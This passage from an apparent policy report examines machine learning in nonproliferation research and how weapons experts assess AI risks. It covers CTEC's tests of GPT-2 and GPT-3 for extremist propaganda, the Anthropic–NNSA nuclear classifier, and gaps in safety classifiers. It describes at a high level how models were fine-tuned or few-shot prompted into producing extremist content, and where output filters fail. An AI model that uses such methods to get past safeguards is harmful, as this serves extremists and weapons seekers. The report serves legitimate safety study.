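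Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, quote the IAEA's director general as saying that the newer light-water reactor ran steadily until early August 2025 and had probably been shut down since. Daily NK takes the discharged water as evidence that both reactors are running, so either the newer one restarted or one of these accounts is wrong.

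### Sandia's cooling-tower network

At Sandia, Zoe Gastelum and Timothy Shead trained their own neural network to tell whether a nuclear power plant was operating. Their study appeared in the same 2018 issue of the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management as Stewart's paper on text processing. Gastelum brought experience from the IAEA, and Shead brought a background in computer graphics and machine learning. Gastelum later spoke at CNS's Asilomar conference on AI.

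They used photographs that people had taken from the ground and posted on Flickr, rather than images from space. They looked for a plume of steam above a cooling tower with curved sides. Such a tower releases a plant's waste heat, so steam usually means the plant is running.

They first checked, without a network, how reliably steam shows that a plant is running. They found 236 photographs of cooling towers near 22 US nuclear sites and used government records to look up each plant's output on the day of the photograph. The plant was running in 96 percent of the photographs that showed steam (precision), and 95 percent of the photographs of running plants showed steam (recall). Even a network that recognized steam perfectly would make the remaining errors, for example when the weather hid a plume. Steam also doesn't distinguish nuclear plants from coal plants, which often have identical towers.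 One of the nuclear sites is next to a coal plant with three such towers.

Gastelum and Shead then built a convolutional neural network, a type of program suited to images. Its first layers pass small filters over a picture, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these patterns into shapes, and the last layers turn the shapes into an answer. The network learns its filters from labeled pictures.

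They labeled 4,460 photographs by hand. Of these, 1,803 showed a cooling tower from outside and 1,193 showed steam. They first trained a small network from scratch and tried more than 10,000 versions of it, but there were too few photographs, and accuracy at recognizing towers ranged from only 60 to 80 percent. About 60 percent of the photographs had no outside view of a tower, so a program that labeled every photograph "no tower" would have done as well as the worst versions.

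They solved this with transfer learning, which means retraining a network that has already learned another task. They started with VGG-16, a public network trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled pictures of animals, food and everyday objects. They kept most of the early layers unchanged, since edges look much the same on everyday objects and cooling towers, then replaced the final layers and retrained the upper part. They also trained the network on rotated, mirrored and stretched copies of the photographs so that it would depend less on the photographer's viewpoint. Accuracy rose to 90.6 percent.

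That figure measures how often the network agreed with the hand labels for towers and steam, not how often it correctly judged whether a plant was running. Gastelum and Shead could check whether a plant was running only for the 236 US photographs. In that set, the same version of the network found 83 percent of the photographs of running plants. It was right 95 percent of the time when it answered "running", but only 66 percent of the time when it answered "not running".

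The 95 percent precision also depends on the share of photographs that show running plants, which the reported rates imply was about 70 percent of the 236. Suppose inspectors had 1,000 photographs of plants that a government had declared shut, and 100 showed plants that were secretly running. The network would flag about 83 of the 100, but also about 117 of the 900 photographs of idle plants, so its precision would be about 42 percent. That is too low to support an accusation, though the network could still help inspectors decide which photographs to look at.

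### What the network may have learned by accident

Gastelum and Shead didn't test which parts of a picture the network relied on. They note that Flickr appeals to serious photographers, so most of the pictures were artistic and digitally processed. The network might have learned to associate steam with a dramatic sky, for example. They also divided the photographs at random between training and testing, so pictures of the same plant could fall into both groups. With 236 validated photographs from 22 sites, or about 11 per site, the network could have done well partly by recognizing familiar places. Testing the network only on plants absent from the training data would have been stricter.

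Later experiments at Sandia found this kind of problem. Models trained to recognize uranium containers were surprisingly sensitive to a picture's background, and the researchers concluded that the models were learning the wrong features.

A program's mistakes can also mislead its users. In *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether an image contained a perfectly formed letter T. When it did, people working without help were right 74 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from that level to more than 90 percent when a program correctly marked the T, but fell to about 68 percent when the program missed the T and marked something else.

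Other researchers have since used different kinds of data. *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks* (2022) describes a network of sensors at a nuclear facility. Selecting the most informative sensors raised a neural network's accuracy from 81 to 88 percent, and those near the cooling tower were consistently useful. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont of Savannah River National Laboratory tried to estimate how much heat a cooling tower releases, instead of only classifying operations as "on" or "off". Such studies need a facility whose true state the researchers can measure, and a policy center is unlikely to have one.

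Sandia also tried to overcome the shortage of pictures by making its own. In *But it Looks so Real! Challenges in Training Models with Synthetic Data*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe a large set of computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The set has about a million images, according to the project's documentation, *Limbo Data*. The software that draws each image also records which pixels belong to the container, so nobody has to label them. *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development* points out that labeling real photographs is expensive and takes experts, who sometimes disagree.

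### Synthetic satellite images for an exercise

Researchers at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, a university of applied sciences in Berlin, made synthetic satellite images for people to study rather than for training a classifier. The images showed an invented country, and participants in a planned tabletop exercise would use them to judge whether it was complying with an arms agreement. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) explains how the images were made.

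Real satellite images were unsuitable. The world has only about 400 nuclear power plants, and the group found just 202 usable images of 185 of them. Frequent high-resolution images of many sites are also very expensive. An exercise needs a series of pictures of one site in which the organizers know exactly what is happening and can change it, and real archives can't show the same plant both obeying and breaking an agreement in the same week.

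The group began with Unity, software for making video games. The software could arrange simple models of reactors, cooling towers and other buildings into a new plant in less than a second. The researchers could then choose the camera angle, time of day and cloud cover, and add cars or steam to show how busy the plant was.

These pictures looked like scenes from a plain video game, so the researchers extracted the outlines in each one and a map of distances from the camera. They gave these to an AI image generator with a text instruction such as "Satellite image of a nuclear power plant in winter". The generator added realistic surfaces and roughly kept the layout. It often lost the cars and steam, which the researchers copied back from the original pictures. When they gave too much weight to the words "fall" or "winter", the generator sometimes drew the background as if seen from near the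 ground, because its training data included few satellite images.

Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, collected more than 30,000 ratings from online workers to test six ways of making these images. Real images averaged 3.75 out of 5 for realism. The best synthetic ones, generated from text alone, scored 3.50. Adding control by making the generator also follow a layout from the game engine lowered the averages to between 2.29 and 3.02. A common automatic measure of image quality was misleading here, since the methods it rated highest tended to look least real to people (a correlation of −0.91).

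The raters also judged whether four pictures showed the same plant, and every method averaged below 3 out of 5. This is a serious problem for the exercise, because participants may report construction that the organizers never intended if the generator changes a roof's shape between two pictures.

Hoster and colleagues also note that the synthetic images didn't yet reproduce the limits of particular satellites, include infrared or radar, or follow a site over time on a real satellite's schedule. With these features added, synthetic images could replace real ones for practice and planning. Organizers could test, for instance, whether a picture every 20 minutes would reveal a convoy that a daily picture would miss.

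Synthetic images can't replace real ones as evidence of what an undiscovered weapons site looks like. Hoster and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic plants reflect their own assumptions and those built into the generator about what a nuclear plant looks like, and a government hiding one would try to avoid those features. CNS had the same difficulty with its missile sites, and a million synthetic pictures based on fewer than 20 known examples wouldn't solve it.

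The same methods make forgery easier. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) asked four people to sort overhead pictures of ordinary places into real and fake. The participants judged 57 percent of the best synthetic pictures to be real, compared with 75 percent of the genuine ones. The test was small and the participants weren't imagery analysts, but fake pictures of a reactor could still mislead the public.

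### What a small center could do for itself

| Project | Engineers | Software and computing | Images and labels | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, uranium mine | Orbital Insight | The company's platform | Commercial images; the company's land-use categories | Stanton Foundation fellowship; free use of the platform |
| Sandia, cooling towers | Sandia staff | A public network, retrained in-house | Flickr photographs, labeled by the researchers; US power-plant records | US National Nuclear Security Administration |
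| Princeton and Berlin, synthetic images | Mostly the Berlin university | A game engine and public image generators | 202 real images; ratings from paid online workers | German Foundation for Peace Research |

Park's group most resembles the team at CNS. Park's group had experts on uranium and satellite images and used a company's model, even though Stanford has one of the world's leading computer science departments. The Princeton program had verification specialists but relied on a technical university for most of the engineering.

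Two people built Sandia's network from a public model and a few thousand photographs, and better software has made such work easier since 2018. A small center with one machine-learning engineer and one weapons specialist could probably build a similar network for a common, visible feature such as steam. It would struggle to build a million-image collection or keep several models up to date, because both take a larger staff and years of funding.

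Hiring more engineers wouldn't solve the shortage of reliably labeled data. Gastelum and Shead could check their network because the US government publishes the daily status of its reactors, and North Korea publishes no such data. For a small center, the most valuable technical skill may therefore be testing other people's models, which means asking what data a model was trained on, whether the test images were really new to it, and how many false alarms it would raise where real cases are rare. The same questions apply to an AI company's claims about its own models, but neither CNS's published imagery work nor ONN's includes a test of this kind.

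## Nonproliferation analysts assessing the weapons risks of AI models

The Middlebury Institute, which houses CNS, is also home to the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), which studies violent movements rather than weapons programs. In 2019, CTEC worked with OpenAI to test whether extremists could use the language model GPT-2 to write propaganda.

### GPT-2 and four kinds of propaganda

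GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed and could stay coherent for several paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and abuse. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and released the others in stages over the next nine months. The largest had about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the process, describes how four outside partners, CTEC and three universities, studied the model during those months.

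Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of CTEC supposed that an extremist group could fine-tune GPT-2 by continuing its training on the group's own writings. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. The white supremacist set consisted of manifestos by men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings. Recent anarchist and Marxist-Leninist manifestos were harder to find, so those sets relied on magazines and political philosophy, including works by Lenin and Mao.

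The researchers gave every version the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces to see whether the model kept to its theme. Each version produced about 50 such texts.

Because ideology is hard to score, the researchers measured vocabulary. They picked out words that were frequent in one version's output and rare in the others', and used software to sort all the texts into topics. The texts from the four versions mostly fell into separate groups, but some strayed from their version's ideology. One white supremacist text attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in that version's training data had set out opponents' arguments to rebut them.

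These measures show that a text sounds like its sources, but not that it would persuade anyone or pass as human writing. CTEC planned a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell real extremist texts from generated ones, but had not yet run it.

The researchers also tested GROVER, an existing detector of machine-written text. It missed most of the output from the fine-tuned versions but flagged almost no human writing. CTEC argued that if the detector flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, experts would have good reason to suspect that the network was using a language model. That is true only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than one percent of human posts, because a 1 percent false-alarm rate would make an ordinary group of human writers look equally suspicious. CTEC's sample was too small to show that the rate was low enough.

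### What the GPT-2 test changed

In August 2019, OpenAI said its partners' research would factor into its future release decisions. That November, OpenAI listed CTEC's result among its main findings and released the full model in the same post.

A survey by Cornell University seems to have had more influence. Readers gave news stories by the largest version an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and students had already published a similar model.

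OpenAI needed to know how much danger the largest version would add, and the Cornell researchers had answered that question. CTEC had compared ideologies instead of model sizes, so its results could not show whether the largest version was any more useful to extremists than the one already available. OpenAI used CTEC's work to describe a risk, and three CTEC researchers became co-authors of its report, but there is no sign that the work delayed or changed the release.

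### GPT-3 and the end of fine-tuning

A year later, CTEC tested GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) point out that producing propaganda had become much easier. To fine-tune GPT-2, they had rented a modest cloud computer that a small extremist group might afford and trained the model for 10 to 12 hours. The fine-tuned model could write only in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no further training because it could pick up a style and a point of view from a few examples in the prompt.

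In one experiment, McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 neutral questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and got mostly accurate, neutral answers. They then repeated the questions after giving GPT-3 three example questions with answers from a believer's point of view. This time GPT-3 answered as a believer would, and stayed consistent on details of the theory that weren't in the examples. It could also imitate discussions among several participants on an extremist forum and write understandable propaganda in Russian.

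The published examples came from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking. But McGuffie and Newhouse don't report how many prompts they tried or how often GPT-3 failed. They judged the danger by comparing the output with research on how people become radicalized, and again recommended a survey of readers. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about an unregulated copy of the model. They called for safeguards by developers, detection tools, and public education about machine-written text.

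OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 through a controlled online service, and CTEC got access through the company's program for academics, so the findings could not have delayed the model's release. The study matters here mainly because it required less technical skill than the GPT-2 test, which had taken someone who could prepare training data and fine-tune a neural network. With GPT-3, a tester only needed to know how extremists write and recognize a good imitation, though data skills would still have helped CTEC measure how often the model succeeded.

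### CNS and the technology companies

CNS became interested in language models after the release of ChatGPT. According to its *Chat GPT and the Future of Nonproliferation* (2023), the center published its first article on the subject in March 2023, and at a seminar that May it reviewed OpenAI's disclosure of the proliferation risks.

In November, CNS (2023) listed the people working on AI safety and governance, who were mostly specialists in weapons or treaties. Nomsa Ndongwe, for example, had worked for years in Geneva on efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Robert Shaw, Miles Pomper and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress had warned in a report on 3D-printed weapons parts that generative AI might make such parts easier to produce. The main exception was Ian Stewart, who had built software in London for reading news and scientific papers.

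Allison Berke and Natasha Bajema were studying whether LLMs could reduce the need for tacit knowledge in making biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can't fully write down, such as a technician's sense of when a cell culture is going wrong. Jeffrey Lewis was working with Bajema on AI in nuclear command and control. CNS listed his satellite imagery team separately, under the use of AI as a research tool.

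CNS also said it was in discussions with "leading tech firms and regulators" on topics that included red teaming models and evaluating whether they could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It didn't name the firms or say who would do the testing. The amount of AI work it could do would depend on outside funding.

Red teaming was still a plan two months later, when CNS listed it first in the research agenda it presented at its January 2024 seminar with OpenAI's Sarah Shoker. The outcome of the talks with companies is not public. Since then, CNS's published work on the subject has consisted of a framework, a guide and a survey of experts.

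### Stewart's framework

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production Processes* (Stewart, 2024) starts from the premise that language models sold to the public should not help anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It sets out five ways they might do so.

| Possible contribution | Stewart's judgment in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Outlining a production process | Possible, but books and websites probably already have the information |
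| Helping a user solve technical problems | Possible with text, and soon perhaps with photographs and video |
| Writing code to simulate a design or process | Likely to be one of the most important kinds of help |
| Designing parts | Beyond the models of the time, but urgent to prevent if it became possible |
| Sending designs to a manufacturing service | Not yet possible, but an obvious concern if models could design parts |

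Stewart also proposed asking, for each, whether the model can produce anything relevant, and whether the output adds something new, especially tacit knowledge, or just repackages what is online. The remaining questions are whether blocking the output would be proportionate, whether the law already restricts it, and whether control is practical when anyone can download some models and run them without the developer's safeguards.

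A student who asks a model for the main stages of a country's nuclear fuel industry could find the same answer in a textbook, and a ban would hamper ordinary teaching. Stewart would not restrict such answers in most cases. But if an engineer asks the model to find the fault in a part for a sensitive machine, the model may be doing the job of an experienced colleague. Export controls cover technical assistance as well as goods, so Stewart warned that a company whose model gave such help to a foreign user could be found in breach of them.

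Simulation was the existing model ability that worried him most. Engineers use specialist software to model missiles and reactors, and LLMs had learned from vast amounts of code. He expected LLMs to make this software easier to use at first, and perhaps to replace some of it later.

The models were limited in ways that gave some protection, since they made things up, had not been trained for engineering, and lacked specialist knowledge. Stewart warned that this protection could disappear rapidly as models improved, so developers also needed deliberate safeguards. The main one he discussed was a classifier that checks a model's output and blocks anything dangerous. Somebody must identify examples of dangerous output before the classifier can be trained. It may also miss dangerous answers in less common languages, and a developer who builds on a freely available model can leave it out. Strict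 filtering could also stop nonproliferation researchers from using a model to analyze documents about weapons programs, so he suggested that companies consider giving approved users less restricted access.

Stewart argued from expertise and ran no systematic test. His only direct evidence was the paper's cover image, which he made by asking an image generator for a picture about LLMs and the spread of CBRN weapons. The result looked like a control room, but its text was gibberish, which he took as a sign that such tools could not handle engineering design. Some of his judgments therefore applied only to the models of early 2024. His questions have stayed more relevant because they don't depend on a particular model's abilities.

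Expertise alone can't settle his second question, whether a model adds anything new. One way to answer it is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some volunteers a model, give others only ordinary internet access, and compare how well they do on the same task. Researchers often have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps people of that skill level. Stewart recommended that others develop "robust evaluations" but didn't say how much help would be too much.

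Stewart's framework drew on both sides of his career. The five contributions reflect knowledge of engineering and export controls, and his account of how classifiers fail reflects the kind of knowledge people gain by working with text-processing software. He presented the work at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) in February 2024, along with ways AI could help inspectors, according to VCDNP's *Generative AI and Non-Proliferation* (2024). He doesn't appear to have tested a model afterward, and the later pieces in CNS's *Ian Stewart Articles* are about export controls and trade. There is no evidence that an AI developer adopted the framework.

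### A guide and a survey of experts

In a 2024 guide for diplomats, supported by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Bajema argues that many people in her field had wrongly dismissed AI as a digital technology with little bearing on the physical work of making weapons. The guide contains no new experiments.

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) collected new evidence from people rather than from models. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for the one-year study. Mara Zarka worked at the VCDNP, which CNS and the Austrian foreign ministry founded in 2010. The researchers interviewed specialists, sent out a survey with about 150 questions, and held a workshop where participants used forecasting techniques to imagine how AI and weapons programs might interact over the next five to ten years.

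The specialists broadly agreed that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It could speed up the work of states and groups that already had expertise, but it couldn't give a beginner the materials, equipment and practical skill that a weapons program requires. For instance, a nuclear weapon still requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which software can't produce. The specialists expected AI to have its greatest near-term effect on planning and disinformation.

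Bajema and Zarka also objected that research on AI and biological weapons focused on people's capabilities and neglected their intentions. Most armed groups prefer methods they know, and conventional weapons are usually easier to get. Greater capability might therefore have little effect on the number of attacks. They thought the focus on biology was also diverting resources from nuclear and chemical risks.

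The survey is stronger evidence on some questions than on others, because the number of respondents varied. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question, 29 to 53 each biological one, and 17 to 34 each chemical one. If 12 of 20 randomly sampled experts agreed with a statement, the true share among all such experts could be from about 40 to 80 percent, and the uncertainty here is greater because the respondents were not a random sample. The published overview gives results in words such as "most" and "a majority", so readers can't tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. According to the main text, the best-equipped states gain the most from AI, but according to an appendix, actors of middling ability gain the greatest advantage in biological and chemical weapons.

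Bajema and Zarka relied on expert judgment because there were few historical cases of AI in weapons programs. That is a good reason to ask experts about intent or how a real program might use AI, but a weaker reason to ask them what a model can do, since researchers can test the model. Bajema and Zarka seem to have recognized this, because they recommended measuring the weapons-related abilities of many leading models and repeating the tests often.

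Developers were already running such tests, mostly on biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, covers uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red teaming and several tests of laboratory knowledge. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

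This doesn't directly contradict the survey, because the experts judged what was likely, while Anthropic applied a precautionary rule that took effect unless the company could show that the risk was low. But the trials directly affected how Anthropic released its model, and no comparable effect of CNS's work is known.

Bajema and Zarka suggested that many would-be weapons makers might not turn to AI in the near term because traditional methods were cheaper or more reliable. Reports from a year later weaken that argument. According to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Trevithick's *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (2026) describes other uses that the safeguards did not prevent. These cases show that some people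 did turn to AI, but not how much it helped them or whether anyone without existing expertise came close to making a weapon.

### Nuclear testing and government secrets

A private company can test its model's knowledge of biology with the help of academic scientists, but much of the important information about nuclear weapons is classified, and a company without access to it can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is wrong or dangerously correct. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA official Wendin Smith called the agency "uniquely situated" to help with this kind of evaluation.

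NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. The two organizations then built a classifier, which Semafor and other outlets reported on in August 2025. Anthropic describes how they divided the work. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a secrecy level low enough to share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

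This dealt with the problem Stewart had identified, that someone must specify what dangerous output looks like before a classifier can learn to find it. The artificial prompts also meant that the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information and Anthropic didn't have to hand over users' conversations.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, because the only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. Harmful conversations about nuclear weapons are much rarer in real traffic, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the classifier's flags could be false alarms.

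The test could not show that the false-alarm rate was low enough. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true rate could be nearly 4 percent (3 ÷ 80, by the rule of three).

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. It correctly flagged prompts from the company's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. It also flagged harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, which a second system cleared by summarizing flagged conversations in groups. An analyst of Iran's nuclear program could easily have been flagged, which is the kind of side effect Stewart had warned about.

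Anthropic credited the result to "government domain expertise and industry technical capabilities". Here the developer wanted weapons knowledge from its partner and supplied the machine learning itself. That is strong evidence against the idea that data skills made nonproliferation specialists useful to AI companies, although it comes from a single partnership, with a government agency that could offer secrets no research center has. Anthropic announced separately that it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way.

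### Jeffrey Lewis and the Frontier Red Team

Lewis, who had directed the imagery team, is the clearest personal link between CNS's open-source work and an AI developer. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) lists him as a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in the biography accompanying its announcement of a February talk, *Open Source Windows on China's Nuclear Forces, Policy and Strategy* (2026). He was still at Middlebury then. His later CISAC profile, *Jeffrey Lewis*, also lists the role.

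It isn't clear from the biographies when Lewis joined, whether he is paid, or whether he is an employee or an outside adviser. There is no public record of which models he has examined, what he found, or whether his findings affected a release. There is also no public evidence that he took part in the NNSA's tests, which had begun nearly two years before the talk.

The team's published work offers few clues. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and features research mostly on software security and cryptography. Earlier entries on the team's blog include tests of Claude's hacking ability and an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic published its full account of the NNSA partnership there too, but the blog sometimes carries other teams' work, and the company's policy and safeguards staff built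 the classifier.

Judging by his background, Lewis was more likely appointed for his knowledge of weapons than for his data skills. His degrees are in philosophy, political science and policy studies, and his team at CNS relied on companies for its trained models. His reputation may also have helped. He advised the US secretary of state on international security from 2022 to 2025 and sits on the board that sets the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock. Anthropic may also have wanted an experienced investigator to help identify who was misusing its models, but no public record shows that Lewis did this.

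Open-source analysts' knowledge of the public literature on weapons is especially relevant to Stewart's second question, because judging whether a model's answer goes beyond what is already available requires knowing that literature very well. NNSA staff can compare an answer with classified facts, while an analyst like Lewis can say whether a determined reader could have found the same thing in old reports, photographs and trade records. An analyst who relies only on public sources can also explain that judgment to a company's engineers without disclosing secrets. This work would draw on years of open-source research but wouldn't require training a model or processing satellite images.

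## The 2026 Asilomar conference and its principles

On April 8 and 9, 2026, CNS held a conference at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where more than 100 people discussed how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. Lewis, whom Stanford had introduced two months earlier as a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, spoke there. CNS wanted the meeting to start a lasting exchange, which it calls the Asilomar Process, between AI developers, governments and weapons experts.

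The name deliberately recalls a 1975 conference at Asilomar, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. That conference became a famous case of scientists governing their own field. A separate conference marked its fiftieth anniversary, and Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers there endorsed controls on the data used to train biological AI models. That endorsement is easy to confuse with what CNS did.

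### Who came and what they discussed

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) reports in *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) that the participants came from AI companies, US national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and other research organizations. The center's conference program, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), names only the speakers and moderators. Two of them worked for leading AI developers: Richard Johnson of OpenAI, a former Pentagon official, and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind. The Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the Swiss foreign ministry each had a speaker. Nobody spoke for Anthropic, and the program listed Lewis's affiliation as CNS and Middlebury.

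The first morning covered how AI had changed the technical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons, for states and for terrorists. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave the keynote. Two panels then discussed ways to reduce the risks, including self-regulation by companies and better red teaming. Ian Stewart of CNS and Kunkle sat on one of the panels. Lewis joined a roundtable with Will Marshall, the head of the satellite company Planet, and George Lee of Goldman Sachs, who is apparently the Middlebury graduate whose donation paid for the event.

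Participants also split into small groups. In one, Sam Lair of CNS's Open Source Team spoke about AI tools for forecasting proliferation. Other groups covered biological threats and governance. On the second day, a panel discussed how AI could affect escalation in a crisis, and CNS and Stanford researchers demonstrated AI tools.

The participants had little time to draft principles together. The program suggested that the first day's groups discuss some "if time permits", and principles came last on the list for a two-hour closing session. CNS published the finished text ten weeks later, on June 18. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) contains seven principles that the conference's secretariat adopted "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. No participant, company or government signed them.

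### Principles for governments and for nobody in particular

The first principle is that AI must protect human survival. It requires AI systems to strengthen, and never weaken, the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons. Compliance seems hard to check because the principle doesn't specify who must act, and there is no agreed way to measure such a barrier.

The second principle mainly concerns nuclear-armed states. Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, so people must be able to review and override an AI system's recommendations, even under severe time pressure. Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI that supports these decisions. Governments should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only after someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. Few existing systems have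 had to pass such a demanding test.

A country's own auditors could check much of this, but its rivals could not. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who spoke at the conference, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that international limits on AI in this field are unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. An inspector might confirm that an officer has to approve every launch order, but a software update could remove that step the next day.

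The third principle is that AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability. Governments would have to take most of the steps listed under it, such as confidence-building measures and "behavioral arms control", which restricts what states do rather than what they own. Outsiders could see whether two governments had agreed, for example, to warn each other before testing an AI-assisted early-warning system, but they couldn't tell whether the agreement had prevented a war.

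The sixth principle calls for globally inclusive governance and for pairing any limits on dangerous technology with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting weapons. The conference itself made a weak start on inclusion, since the speakers in its session on international perspectives, who covered South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia, all worked at American institutions.

The last principle is that AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons or attacks on the places that handle them. Developers could do much of the work of preventing disinformation, and outsiders could test that work fairly well by asking an image or video generator for a hundred fake missile launches and counting the refusals. A laboratory's defenses against sabotage would be much harder to verify, because its operators have good reason to keep them secret.

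### What developers would have to do

The fourth principle gives companies that build frontier AI a "special responsibility" to help anticipate nuclear and biological risks. They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these could make weapons easier to build or more tempting to use, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Berke and colleagues call AI companies "geopolitical actors" and say that the companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations should put preventing extinction first.

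Outsiders can partly check whether companies meet the duty to assess capabilities, since some publish safety reports on new models. But the principle doesn't specify which tests are good enough, who should run them, what result should stop a release or whether the company has to publish anything. A developer could ask its model a few questions about uranium enrichment, get worrying answers, release the model anyway and still say it had assessed the model. To make compliance checkable, a company would have to name its tests in advance, state which results would delay a release and let outside experts repeat the tests.

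The duty also applies only before "release". Under this wording, a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to assess it, even though its employees or a thief could misuse the model during that time.

Anthropic had already gone further than this principle in 2025, with its trials on biological weapons and the stricter safeguards that followed. So the principle would matter most for developers that do less. It could also help if it led to agreed tests, since companies' own tests are hard to compare.

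The principles have a companion article by the same five authors in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke et al., 2026) proposes more specifically that developers and outside experts decide together, in a standing forum, which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. It points out that Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model the day before the conference because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The article argues that companies have often stopped short of restricting valuable models and that such decisions should not depend on each company's judgment.

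They reason that companies will usually notice a new capability first but will need weapons experts to tell them whether it is dangerous. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration divided the work on their nuclear classifier in much the same way. If this is right, CNS can offer developers its knowledge of weapons, which doesn't depend on having a data team.

### AI in monitoring and verification

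The fifth principle, on using AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities, probably reflects open-source experience most clearly. Berke and colleagues think AI could significantly improve this work, including detecting the diversion of material to weapons programs. But because a wrong judgment could be so serious, they say AI must not weaken existing standards for explainability, objectivity, validity, the origin of data, and human accountability. They say users should also protect people's privacy and safety, avoid releasing information that would help someone build a weapon, and secure the AI models so that weapons programs can't use them to avoid detection.

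Several earlier projects would have had difficulty meeting these standards. Explainability means a person can find out why a program gave its answer. Sandia's researchers did not test this for their cooling-tower network. Validity means a program detects what its makers claim it does, but OmniSci never reported how many of its candidate missile sites were real. The machine translations that Stewart's group used in London could change over time, which made the origin of its data a problem.

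If the developers of a monitoring program publish their methods, others can check most of this, for example by running the program on places whose activities are known. They could not do so with a program that a government keeps secret. The principle also sets no limit on false alarms, which are the main weakness of any search for something as rare as a hidden weapons site.

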